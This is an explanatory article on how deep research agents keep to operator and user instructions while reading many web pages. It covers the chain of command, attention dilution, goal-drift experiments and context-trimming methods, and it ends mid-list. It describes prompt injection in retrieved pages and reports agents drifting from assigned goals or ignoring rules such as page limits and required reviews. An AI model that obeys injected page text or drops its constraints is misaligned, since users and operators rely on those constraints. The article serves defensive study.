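# How deep research agents keep to their instructions while reading many web sources

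## Deep research agents and the instructions they work under

A deep research agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans, searches the web, reads pages, searches again based on what it has read, and finally writes a report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) describes products of this kind from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity that visit hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes. These products appeal to users because they read pages the users would never open themselves.

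A deep research agent takes instructions from an operator and a user. The operator is the business or developer that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions. The user is the person who asks for the research, and their request, with all its conditions, is the brief. Both sets of instructions are short and are usually finished before the first search. Nearly everything the agent reads after that is retrieved content, meaning text it fetches during the run that neither the operator nor the user wrote or checked.

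In an invented example, an operator requires the agent to use sources from 2025 or later, to cite every figure, and never to put a client's name in a search query. A user asks for a 1,200-word comparison of three heat-pump suppliers. The user attaches a price list and says that its prices are the figures of record and that the agent must not contact the suppliers. The price list is supplied material, meaning documents or facts that the user or operator provides.

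Only one of these instructions, the request for a comparison, states the goal. Most of the others are side constraints, which limit how the agent may do the job. If the agent loses track of the goal, its report will be obviously wrong, but it can break a side constraint and still turn in a report that looks good. For example, someone reading a sound comparison of heat pumps couldn't tell from it that the agent's eleventh query included the client's name.

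### The loop, step by step

The agent starts by breaking the brief into smaller questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, write this planning step as a function,

$P = M_{plan}(q_0, K)$

where $q_0$ is the user's question, $K$ is whatever else the agent has to go on, and $P$ is a list of subgoals $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$. For the heat pumps, the subgoals might be efficiency ratings, warranty terms and delivery times for each supplier. The agent then turns each subgoal into search queries:

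$Q_i = M_{ask}(P, s_i, E)$

Here $E$ is the evidence gathered so far. It grows with every page the agent reads, so the queries for the third subgoal depend on what the agent found under the first two.

The user's question $q_0$ appears in the first formula but not the second, so taken literally, the brief affects a search query only through the plan. In many agents, the original request is still in the model's context when it writes the query. But the notation shows where a side constraint can get lost, since a plan that is a list of topics to look up has no natural place for the rule about client names.

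The agent then searches and reads, and may repeat both steps tens to hundreds of times in a single run. After each round it decides whether to follow up a lead, change angle, dig into one source or stop. Luo and colleagues identify this feedback from reading to planning as a separate security boundary, because it lets retrieved text affect where the research goes. That influence is usually desirable. For example, if a page mentions that a supplier is about to withdraw a model, the agent should look into it. But a page can also steer the research towards matters nobody asked about.

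Finally, the agent selects from its evidence and writes the report. A rule such as "cite every figure" applies only at this stage, perhaps an hour after the agent received the operator's instructions, and the agent can technically comply by adding citations that don't support the figures. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in generative search engines' answers.

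### What the model has in front of it

At each step, the model works only from its context, which is all the text available to it, and has no separate memory of the run. Every model has a maximum context size, called its context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tools and decides what goes into the context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out the cycle of tool use. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, such as a browser. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a new message, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model ends its turn.

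Each message carries a role, a label for where the text came from. The application attaches this label and the model cannot alter it. OpenAI uses five roles: system for its own messages, developer for the operator's, user, assistant for whatever the model writes, and tool for the output of programs. (Other companies' interfaces often put the operator's instructions in the system message.) In the heat-pump run the context fills up like this:

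| Step | Text that enters the context | Role | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Standing rules, descriptions of the tools | developer | The operator |
| Start | The brief, with the price list attached | user | The user, and whoever drew up the list |
| Plan | Subgoals for the three suppliers | assistant | The model |
| Search | A query | assistant | The model |
| Search | A list of results | tool | The search engine and the site owners |
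| Read | The text of a page | tool | Anyone who can publish a page |
| Write | The report | assistant | The model |

The labels are coarse. Text that arrives through a program gets the same tool label whether it comes from a national testing laboratory or a supplier's marketing department. The user label is no more exact, since OpenAI says that role is also a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model.

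The proportions change quickly during a run. Suppose the operator's rules and the brief come to 2,000 tokens, the price list to 6,000, and an average web page to 4,000. Before the first search the instructions make up a quarter of the context. After ten pages the context holds 48,000 tokens and the instructions are 4.2% of it. After 60 pages the sum is

2,000 + 6,000 + (60 × 4,000) = 248,000 tokens,

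of which the instructions are 0.8% and the price list 2.4%. The remaining 96.8% is text by strangers. These figures leave out the agent's own plans and queries and the lists of search results, so the real shares would be somewhat lower. A share of 0.8% doesn't show that the agent will disobey, since a model does not settle conflicts by counting tokens. It does show how much other text an instruction has to hold its own against.

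Some systems avoid putting everything into one context. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* documents a working system in which one model coordinates a planner, a set of research workers and a writer. The planner produces a structured plan that includes the constraints on the answer. Each worker is a sub-agent, a separate model run with its own context. It takes one self-contained query, reads the relevant part of the plan and returns notes on its findings, its sources and the remaining gaps. By default, up to six workers run at once. The writer has no search tools and works from the plan, the notes and the captured sources. The user's uploaded documents go in a separate field from the conversation.

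This keeps each context short, but it means the planner has to pass instructions on to the workers. An operator can put standing rules into every worker's prompt, while a condition that appears only in the user's brief depends much more on the planner copying it into the plan.

NVIDIA's design also limits agents in two ways. The planner can list preferred tools for a query, and the worker is prompted to try them in order, but it can still call any tool available for that request. When a registered data source is excluded, however, the software removes the tools tied to it before the agent starts, so the model cannot call them. An operator could enforce the rule about client names in the same way, with a filter that rejects any query containing one. No such filter exists for an instruction like "Write a fair comparison", so compliance depends on the model.

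### Who may instruct the agent

OpenAI uses a ranking it calls the chain of command to determine which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. In the October 2025 text, root rules come first. OpenAI sets them in the document itself, and nobody can override them. Next come system-level rules, which OpenAI can vary from product to product, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines rank below these and are defaults that even hints from the context can override. Tool output, file attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages come last and have no authority.

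An instruction from a higher level overrides one from a lower level, and within a level a later message overrides an earlier one. If the user decides halfway through that 800 words would do, 800 replaces 1,200. If the user asks for a field trial from 2022, the operator's date rule still takes precedence. A web page that the agent fetches after both messages has no level, so being later gives it no precedence over them.

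The agent should treat a web page only as information, because the page's presence in the context is no evidence that the operator or user wants its instructions followed. Anybody can publish a page, and third parties decide how it ranks in search results. In OpenAI's words, "a random web page should not be trusted at all" as a source of instructions. Its contents can still change the report, and often should. If a page reports that a supplier has cut its warranty from ten years to five, the agent should weigh that as evidence. If the same page tells AI systems to rank that supplier first, that line is evidence that somebody is trying to influence AI systems. Text like this, which poses as an instruction to the agent, is known as prompt injection.

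The rule is a default, and people with authority can delegate some of their authority to other text. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file. Similarly, the heat-pump user could tell the agent to compare suppliers by the criteria on a consumer agency's page. OpenAI asks the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask before acting on any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases, the model should make its best guess and point out the assumption in its answer. Delegating authority to a web page also carries a risk, since somebody may have tampered with the page after the user last looked at it.

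The price list is an attachment, so it has no authority to instruct the agent. If a note in the list's margin said to email the supplier for discounts, the agent would not have to follow it. But the list's prices take precedence over any on the web because the user wrote one sentence telling the agent to treat them as the correct figures. The chain of command ranks instructions, and it has no general rule that a user's document is better evidence than a web page. If the agent stops applying the user's instruction, it will treat the price list like any other source of prices.

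Similarly, the agent's own plan may repeat the user's conditions, but the agent is bound by them because they are in the user's message. It isn't obliged to follow a plan that misstates them.

The side constraints in the example also have counterparts in the 2025 text, under the heading of side effects. OpenAI counts sending an email as a side effect, as well as making a web request that contains sensitive user data. The operator has a rule about client names because search providers and network observers can see all the queries an agent issues, as Luo and colleagues point out.

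OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a reorganisation around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", but he also found changes that bear on research agents. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, whereas the older one treated a malicious website as one example of how a model might end up with the wrong goal. A new note tells the model not to get round a prohibition by delegating or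 acting indirectly, so an agent that may not write to the suppliers may not have a sub-agent do it either. But OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the root level down to the user level, where a user can explicitly waive it.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the revision also has a section on using context with care, which covers memories, files and tool results. Under this section, preferences that the model infers from such material never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. The limit of 1,200 words therefore still applies even if earlier conversations suggest that the user likes long reports.

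Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is the Claude Constitution. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's values remain principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the difference.

Documents like these state a company's aims. OpenAI said in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick quotes the same admission from the 2026 version.

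### Three ways to lose an instruction

Suppose the heat-pump report includes an efficiency figure from 2023, which breaks the operator's date rule. This mistake could have happened in three ways.

The rule may no longer have been in the context, because a long run can outgrow the context window and the harness must then remove some text. For long ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI describes a scheme that favours the newest and most relevant text, and warns that the user may not know what the model can still see. The instructions are the oldest text in a research run, so a scheme like this could drop them. Other harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary that may omit the rule. A sub-agent that never received the rule also has to work without it.

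Or the rule may have been in the context word for word, with no other text contradicting it, and the agent still used the 2023 figure. Checking that an instruction is still in the context will not catch this failure, which shows only in the agent's behaviour.

The remaining possibility is that something else overrode the rule. Some overrides are legitimate, as when an operator's instruction takes precedence over a user's. An override is a problem when it comes from text with no authority, such as a notice planted in a web page that the date limit no longer applies. The text doesn't have to be an instruction. The agent might find a price on a supplier's own website, assume it is more recent than the one in the price list, and print it, although the user had already settled which figure to use.

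An engineer with a log of the run can often tell these cases apart. The log shows whether the rule was in the context when the agent chose the figure. If it was, the engineer can remove the suspect page and rerun that step several times, since a model's output varies between runs. If the agent now follows the rule, the page was probably overriding it. If the agent still uses figures from 2023, it had already stopped following the rule before it read the page.

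## How instructions lose influence while still in the context

Explanations of why an agent breaks a rule that is still in its context usually begin with attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from across that context. Each time the model produces a token, it scores every earlier token for relevance to the current position. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information the tokens carry, so a token with a weight of 0.1 supplies a tenth of the result.

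The weight of token $i$ is

$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$

where $s_i$ is its score and the sum runs over every token in the context. Since the weights always add up to 1, each new page takes weight away from the text that was there before. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as a budget of one that more and more positions have to share. Researchers call the effect attention dilution.

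### The dilution sum

Suppose the context holds one instruction token and $n$ tokens of web pages. The page tokens all have the same score, and the instruction token's score is higher by $a$. The instruction token then has the weight

$w = \frac{e^a}{e^a + n}$

With $a = 4.71$, $e^a$ is about 111. Among 1,000 page tokens, the instruction token's weight is 111/1,111, or 10%. After 60 pages, the heat-pump agent has 240,000 page tokens in its context, and the weight falls to 111/240,111, or about 0.05%, even though the rule and its lead $a$ haven't changed.

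For the weight to stay at 10%, the lead would have to grow from 4.71 to 10.19. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) does the same calculation for a weight of one half, which requires a lead of about $\ln n$, or 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 12.4 for 240,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that in the worst case the lead must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the context's length. With 240 times as much text, the extra lead needed is only 5.5, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that ordinary training may not produce it when the relevant facts are scattered thinly through filler.

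The sum is an illustration. A real model computes attention in many parallel units, called heads, in each of its many layers, and a rule can lose influence in one head and keep it in another. The scores are learned and change with the task, so the rule about client names might get a large lead while the model writes a query and none while it reads a warranty table. A rule is also longer than one token, and 12 tokens with the same lead would have a combined weight of 0.55% after 60 pages. Some models correct for dilution by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the context, though *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor for the whole model isn't enough because different heads need different scaling.

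Page tokens also don't all score the same. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that the highest competing score tends to rise as the number of candidates grows. A single phrase in one of the 60 pages, perhaps a remark about which years' test data to trust, could therefore outscore the operator's date rule.

Measurements show dilution in real models. *LaPA²* (2025) tracked the attention that a model gave to a fixed opening passage while it wrote a long text, and found that the passage's share fell roughly in inverse proportion to total length. *LongGuard* (2026) found that guardrail models, which check text for unsafe content, gave less attention to an unsafe passage as harmless text accumulated around it. When the researchers repeated the passage to maintain its share of the text, it received more attention at 32,000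 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not reduce attention in that test.

An older explanation is that an instruction's influence depends on its position in the context. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) showed that models have more trouble using information from the middle of a long prompt than from its beginning or end. This should favour the operator's standing rules, which come first, over a condition that the user adds halfway through a run, which ends up between pages the agent read before and after it. But the paper tested whether models could find facts, and an agent can find a rule and still not follow it.

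*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested separately whether models remember a rule and whether they follow it in ordinary conversations. A user stated a lasting rule, asked several related questions, and then made a request to which the rule applied. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 875 scored answers, of which 79 failed. After each failure, Zhu and Yuan asked the model to restate the rule in a copy of the conversation, and in 70 of the 79 cases it could. Asking an agent to recite its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

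However, their data show little decay as conversations get longer. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures and DeepSeek-v4-Flash none. In a follow-up with six models, compliance with numerical rules had fallen to 79% at turn 50, although the models could still restate every rule. All five of these violations involved counting something within the reply. An agent that exceeds a 1,200-word limit may likewise have miscounted while still trying to follow the limit.

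### Requirements and prohibitions

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found a much steeper decline for some rules. Its agents were working out why part of a web application had timed out. At turn 2 the user told the agent to read a policy file and acknowledge its eight rules. Three rules required the agent to begin every reply with a status label, end it with an audit tag, and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns the user asked for a long write-up of the incident, and software checked that reply against all eight rules.

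Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers, in three versions. The plain version added nothing to the conversation. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third added 20 descriptions with a similar structure but only neutral monitoring vocabulary, to separate the effect of the volume of text from the effect of its content.

At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in 100% of its replies and used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. These are its compliance rates in percent:

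| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number (plain) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No bullet points (plain) | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No bullet points (20 cloud tools added) | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks (plain) | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| No "however" (plain) | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |

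Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist is broader than the data support. In Mistral Large 3, compliance fell far only for the bans on bullet points and code blocks, and it never dropped below 87% for the other three. A model would normally use bullets and code blocks in a long technical write-up, so those two bans probably conflicted most with its default formatting.

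Gamage has rule-by-rule results for only three other models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet ban fell from 60% to 10% in the plain version, but it also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its replies at every depth. Nemotron 120B broke both kinds of rule and showed no steady decline. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, and Gamage couldn't establish why. Gemma had the same conversations as the other models, so a longer context doesn't have to reduce compliance, at least up to the roughly 35,000 tokens the trials reached, which is less than nine pages of the heat-pump run.

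The test that separated the effect of volume from that of content covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Content accounted for 62% of the added tools' effect in Gemini and all of it in Llama, even though the neutral descriptions were longer. In the Mistral table, the extra 10,000 tokens lowered compliance at turn 5 and made no consistent difference after that. This is hard to explain by token count alone, although Gamage found that across all the models, failures rose with the number of tokens and not with the number of turns.

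A competing explanation is that the model may be copying its own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives it another example to follow, but a reply without bullets gives it no comparable example. If the model slips and uses bullets at turn 10, they are still in the context for it to copy at turn 16. Gamage thinks dilution is the main cause but calls this a hypothesis, since commercial providers don't expose attention weights. The experiment also doesn't measure how much copying contributes.

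The heat-pump operator's agent might keep citing every figure, as required, after it has stopped obeying the ban on client names. But Gamage didn't test prohibitions with real consequences, and an agent may follow a ban on leaking names more reliably than a ban on bullet points. In Gamage's tests, the rules also reached the agent through a file rather than the operator's own message.

### Steps or tokens

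Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that agents decline because of the number of steps and not the length of the context. The experiment used nine models, most of them from 2024, on synthetic tasks such as updating account balances or editing a string of characters. Each operation depended on the result of the one before. Mittal delivered the same operations in three ways:

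| Condition | How the operations arrived | Slope | Fall in the odds of success when steps double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 36% |
| Compressed | One per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over state | −0.69 | 50% |
| Padded | All in one message | −0.40 | 33% |

The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds each time the number of steps doubles. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, when it should have helped if a long context were the problem. Putting everything into one message gave lower scores from the start but almost the same slope as the natural condition. Mittal infers that the chain of dependent steps causes the decline.

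The underlying mathematical model assumes that each step succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, so a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $r^H$. In another task, the agents had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. Seven of the nine models solved every chain of two links, but none solved more than a third of the chains of 16. The steps weren't really independent, since accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

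The same arithmetic applies to a side constraint. Suppose the heat-pump agent has a 1% chance of putting the client's name into any one query. Over 60 queries, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or 45%. The rule has the same influence on every query in this example, but a longer run gives the agent more chances to break it.

Mittal's and Gamage's results can both hold, because Mittal never tested how accumulated web pages affect an instruction. Mittal's compressed condition removed earlier work that the agent needed. The padded condition added no filler, and no other condition added irrelevant text while keeping the steps the same. Gamage did add text, but most turns in that experiment were generic requests to continue, with no chain of results through which an error could spread. The measures also differed, since Mittal scored whether the final answer was right and Gamage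 scored whether the model still followed a formatting rule.

Gamage and Mittal disagree on one point, which is why instructions lose influence. Gamage attributes the loss to tokens rather than turns, while Mittal attributes it to steps rather than tokens. An ordinary research run can't separate these explanations, because every page adds both a step and several thousand tokens. An experiment would have to hold the number of searches fixed while varying page length, then do the reverse, and score a side constraint each time. Neither author ran one. Until someone does, Mittal's result is best read as a warning against deleting an agent's own working. It gives no reason to keep the full text of every page.

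A full context window doesn't fully explain long-run failures either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model got stuck in loops in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to the context window filling up.

### Goal drift and copied behaviour

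Experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, provide more direct evidence for copying. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set the goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news articles and emails that contained arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch to it. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measured how much less of its budget the agent put into shares that fit its assigned goal than it did in an undisturbed run.

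When the prompt plainly stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that profit was its only goal, cut drift sharply. In the harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to keeping emissions low. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some of which included more than 90,000 tokens of earlier trading. In the hardest conditions, though, it was slightly slow to sell the shares it already held.

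To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift mostly disappeared, so distance from the instruction could not explain it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Agents drifted further when the context held more random strings, which suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

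The test with a repeated token rules out less than it seems to, because a repeated token is about the easiest filler to ignore. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* attributes dilution to "near-tie" distractors, which are tokens that score almost as high as the one the model needs. Gamage's neutral tool descriptions also did less damage than the realistic ones. Sixty pages about heat pumps are much closer to the subject of the brief than a repeated token or Gamage's tool descriptions, so they could weaken an instruction that survives the same amount of repetitive text.

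Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Under the original pressure, all except GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then gave other models a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, continued the drift. Models that reason before answering did better, but of all the models tested, only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the system prompt's goal.

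A longer test was even harder. GPT-4o-mini first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, and of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Many of the others worked out the correct goal and invested new money to meet it, but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. The effect depends on the setting, since most models recovered fully from inherited mistakes when the task was to order patients in a simulated emergency room.

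OpenAI's chain of command gives a model's own earlier messages no authority, yet in these experiments earlier actions still shaped later ones. Menon and colleagues also tested whether each model would follow the system prompt over a contradictory user message, but the results predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B, for example, was among the better models at following the system prompt but among the worst at resisting inherited drift. A research agent could have the same problem when it takes over another agent's half-finished search. If it has been told to keep the client's name out of its queries but the earlier queries include the name, its context contains both the rule and examples of breaking it.

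### Longer jobs and research runs

All the experiments so far used chatbots or agents with other jobs, but work on websites comes a little closer to deep research. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of agents that browsed websites, administered computers, queried databases or moved objects in a simulator. As they combined more subtasks into one job, success rates held up at first and then dropped sharply, and the drop came earliest on web tasks. They call it "catastrophic forgetting" when an agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context. For example, one shopping agent filtered for new goods but, many pages later, put a "Renewed" item in the basket.

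Such cases are a minority. Forgetting, limited memory and false assumptions made up 27.5% of the failures. The rest came mainly from poor planning, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and earlier mistakes that the agent carried forward. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed well with a human on a sample of 40 runs.

The closest evidence comes from agents doing scientific research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model credits to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents searched the literature and wrote papers, but unlike a typical deep research agent, they spent much of their time on code and experiments.

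The agents acknowledged their rules early on and later ignored several. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and both abstracts were too long. Only one agent used the paid review that the instructions called for. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. This is a less clear violation than the page limit, because the rules let a sub-agent waive the minimum exploration time if it judged the work sufficient.

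Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift and attribute it to the way the agents' contexts deteriorated during compaction, which can delete a rule outright. A software fault also forced the harness to reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and after each reset the agent went back to its project files. It is therefore unclear whether the page limit was still in the context when the agents wrote their overlong papers. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol was a better test, because its harness had the model read an instruction file on every turn. Kirgis and colleagues report that nearly all of the earlier failures recurred. However, the ones they describe are underpowered experiments, a budget exhausted in just over two days and a draft with misformatted figures. In none of these did the agent acknowledge a rule and then ignore it.

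## Keeping retrieved text out of the context

If web pages weaken an instruction by crowding it, a harness can counter this by keeping fewer pages in the context. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much source text was in the final contexts of agents working on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which agents search a fixed collection of documents. In an agent with an ordinary keyword search engine, source text made up 85.0% of the context, not counting the question, system instructions and tool descriptions. Documents that the benchmark doesn't count as evidence for the answer made up 74.4% of the same total, although some of that text may have helped the agent rule out wrong answers or find new search terms.

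Limiting the context's length would raise the instructions' share of it. The heat-pump agent's 2,000 tokens of instructions fell to 0.8% of the context after 60 pages. If the harness capped the context at 32,000 tokens, the instructions would stay above 6%, as long as the harness didn't remove them along with the pages.

### What goes and what stays

| Method | What the harness does | What stays | What the model loses |
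|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Has a model rewrite the history in a shorter form | The summary | Exact wording, and anything the summary omits |
| Discarding all | Deletes every tool result except the latest | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | The text of all earlier pages |
| Keeping the latest | Deletes tool results older than the last few turns | Recent pages in full, and all reasoning and tool calls | The text of older pages |
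| Sub-agents | Runs a separate model on a subtask | The result it returns | The pages behind that result |
| Passage filtering | Scores passages before the agent reads them | The passages with the best scores | The rest, unless the harness stores them |

A harness that summarises needs a rule for when to do it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested triggers based on length, turns and difficulty. On the open web, the length trigger fired at 32,000 tokens, which is equivalent to eight pages in the heat-pump example. The turn trigger fired after ten turns, however long the pages were. For the difficulty trigger, a model read the agent's reasoning at each step and labelled the step as struggling if the reasoning described repeated failures or a lack of progress. The harness summarised when half of the last ten steps had that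 label, so that it wouldn't interrupt a search that was going well.

Trimming takes less compute because no model has to write anything. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built one version into OpenCode, an open-source harness. It keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces older output with a short placeholder. The tool's name and arguments remain, so the agent can see that it opened a supplier's warranty page and can open it again, but it can no longer read the warranty terms. The paper cites Anthropic's report that clearing old tool results improved search agents' performance on an internal test by 29%.

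As a side effect of trimming by message type, the harness keeps a price list that is in the user's message but deletes the same list as an old tool result if the agent opened it with a file tool.

Researchers use the name "discard-all" for quite different operations. Xia and colleagues delete old tool results but keep the agent's reasoning. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delete the whole run and restart the agent with only the original question. A harness that restarts the agent this way would need to restore any condition that the user added after the original question.

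Sub-agents keep pages out of the main context altogether. In the version that Xia and colleagues tested, the main agent decides when to call a sub-agent, assigns it a task and gets back a summary of the outcome. As with NVIDIA's research workers, the main agent has to pass any side constraint on to the sub-agent.

Harnesses often combine these methods. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a harness that first replaces the text of long, old tool results with a marker. If the context keeps growing, the harness summarises the older part of the run and keeps recent rounds in full. The harness puts the agent's mandate before the summary, and the agent can look up the deleted details in a log. Developers also train agents to manage their own context, as in *Traverse* (2026), where the agent decides when to save a summary and clear the rest.

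### Choosing what the agent reads

Summarising and trimming deal with text after the agent has read it. *QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) filters search results before the agent reads them. It selects only which retrieved snippets to add to the context, and leaves the instructions, the user's question and the agent's own reasoning unchanged.

The filter uses the agent's own model as the judge. The researchers first identify a few attention heads that reliably attend to the answer when it appears in a retrieved text. During a run, the model then processes a batch of snippets twice, once with the user's question and once without it. The filter records how much more attention each word piece receives when the question is present, and ignores any decreases. For a snippet $d$ of $|d|$ tokens, the score is

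$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \frac{-\sum_{u \in d} p_h(u) \ln p_h(u)}{\ln |d|}$

where $H$ is the set of chosen heads and $p_h(u)$ is token $u$'s share of the extra attention in head $h$. The fraction is an entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and measures how widely the extra attention is spread. In a snippet of 16 tokens, a head that puts all the extra attention on one token contributes 0, and a head that spreads it evenly over four contributes $\ln 4 / \ln 16$, or 0.5. Tan and colleagues reason that a supporting sentence usually involves several relevant words, such as a name, a value and a date, while a chance match produces a single spike.

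If each search returns five snippets, the filter adds three from each batch it scores to the context, where they stay for the rest of the run. It puts the others in a store outside the context and can score them again later. The filter has no minimum score, so it will add three poor snippets if no better ones are available.

With a small search model, DeepDiver-7B, the filter raised success on BrowseComp-Plus from 13.8% to 17.2% and cut the tokens processed per run from 177,000 to 54,000. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, success rose by an average of 2.35 percentage points, while token use fell by about 45% and running time by about 30%. The much stronger OpenResearcher-30B was no more accurate with the filter (53.0%, against 53.2% without it), so it benefited only by using less compute. When the filter judged only the current results and discarded the rejects instead of storing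 them, DeepDiver's success fell to 14.9% and its token use rose to 129,000. Tan and colleagues suggest that the agent had to search again for evidence it had lost.

Text can be relevant to the question, however, and still violate the operator's instructions. For example, a 2023 efficiency trial of the right heat pump would probably score well on relevance even though it breaks the operator's rule about dates.

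Kim and colleagues' interface, IndexAct, lets an agent refine a search without reading any passages. The agent filters and combines sets of documents and gets back counts. It might learn that 400 documents mention a supplier and 12 of those also mention a warranty, and only then ask to read the relevant passages. With IndexAct, an agent using GPT-5.4 nano answered 73.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, with an average of 13,960 tokens of history in its context. With the next best interface, RARG, it answered 69.4% correctly with 27,896 tokens.

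A shorter context doesn't explain this result by itself. When Kim and colleagues replaced the counts with an indication of whether any documents matched, the context became slightly shorter, but accuracy fell from 74.0% to 62.0% and the agent read more source text. The counts evidently helped the agent decide where to look. IndexAct needs its own index of the whole collection, while an agent on the open web normally depends on someone else's search engine.

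### How long searches end

Xia and colleagues investigated what goes wrong when a search agent keeps everything in its context, which the results above don't explain. They used four open models, GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5, with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. They left out closed models because the analysis required the models' reasoning, which companies usually hide.

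Xia and colleagues tested the agents on three web search benchmarks, BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and xbench-DeepSearch. BrowseComp's questions have short answers that are hard to find on the web but easy to check, and the researchers used a sample of 100 of them. Each agent had at most 100 turns per question, and the researchers generally ran every experiment five times.

They sorted the runs by how they ended:

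- The agent gave up and offered no clear answer.
- It gave an answer, but its reasoning admitted that it hadn't confirmed every condition in the question.
- It gave an answer that it believed met every condition.
- It reached the limit on turns or context and gave no answer.

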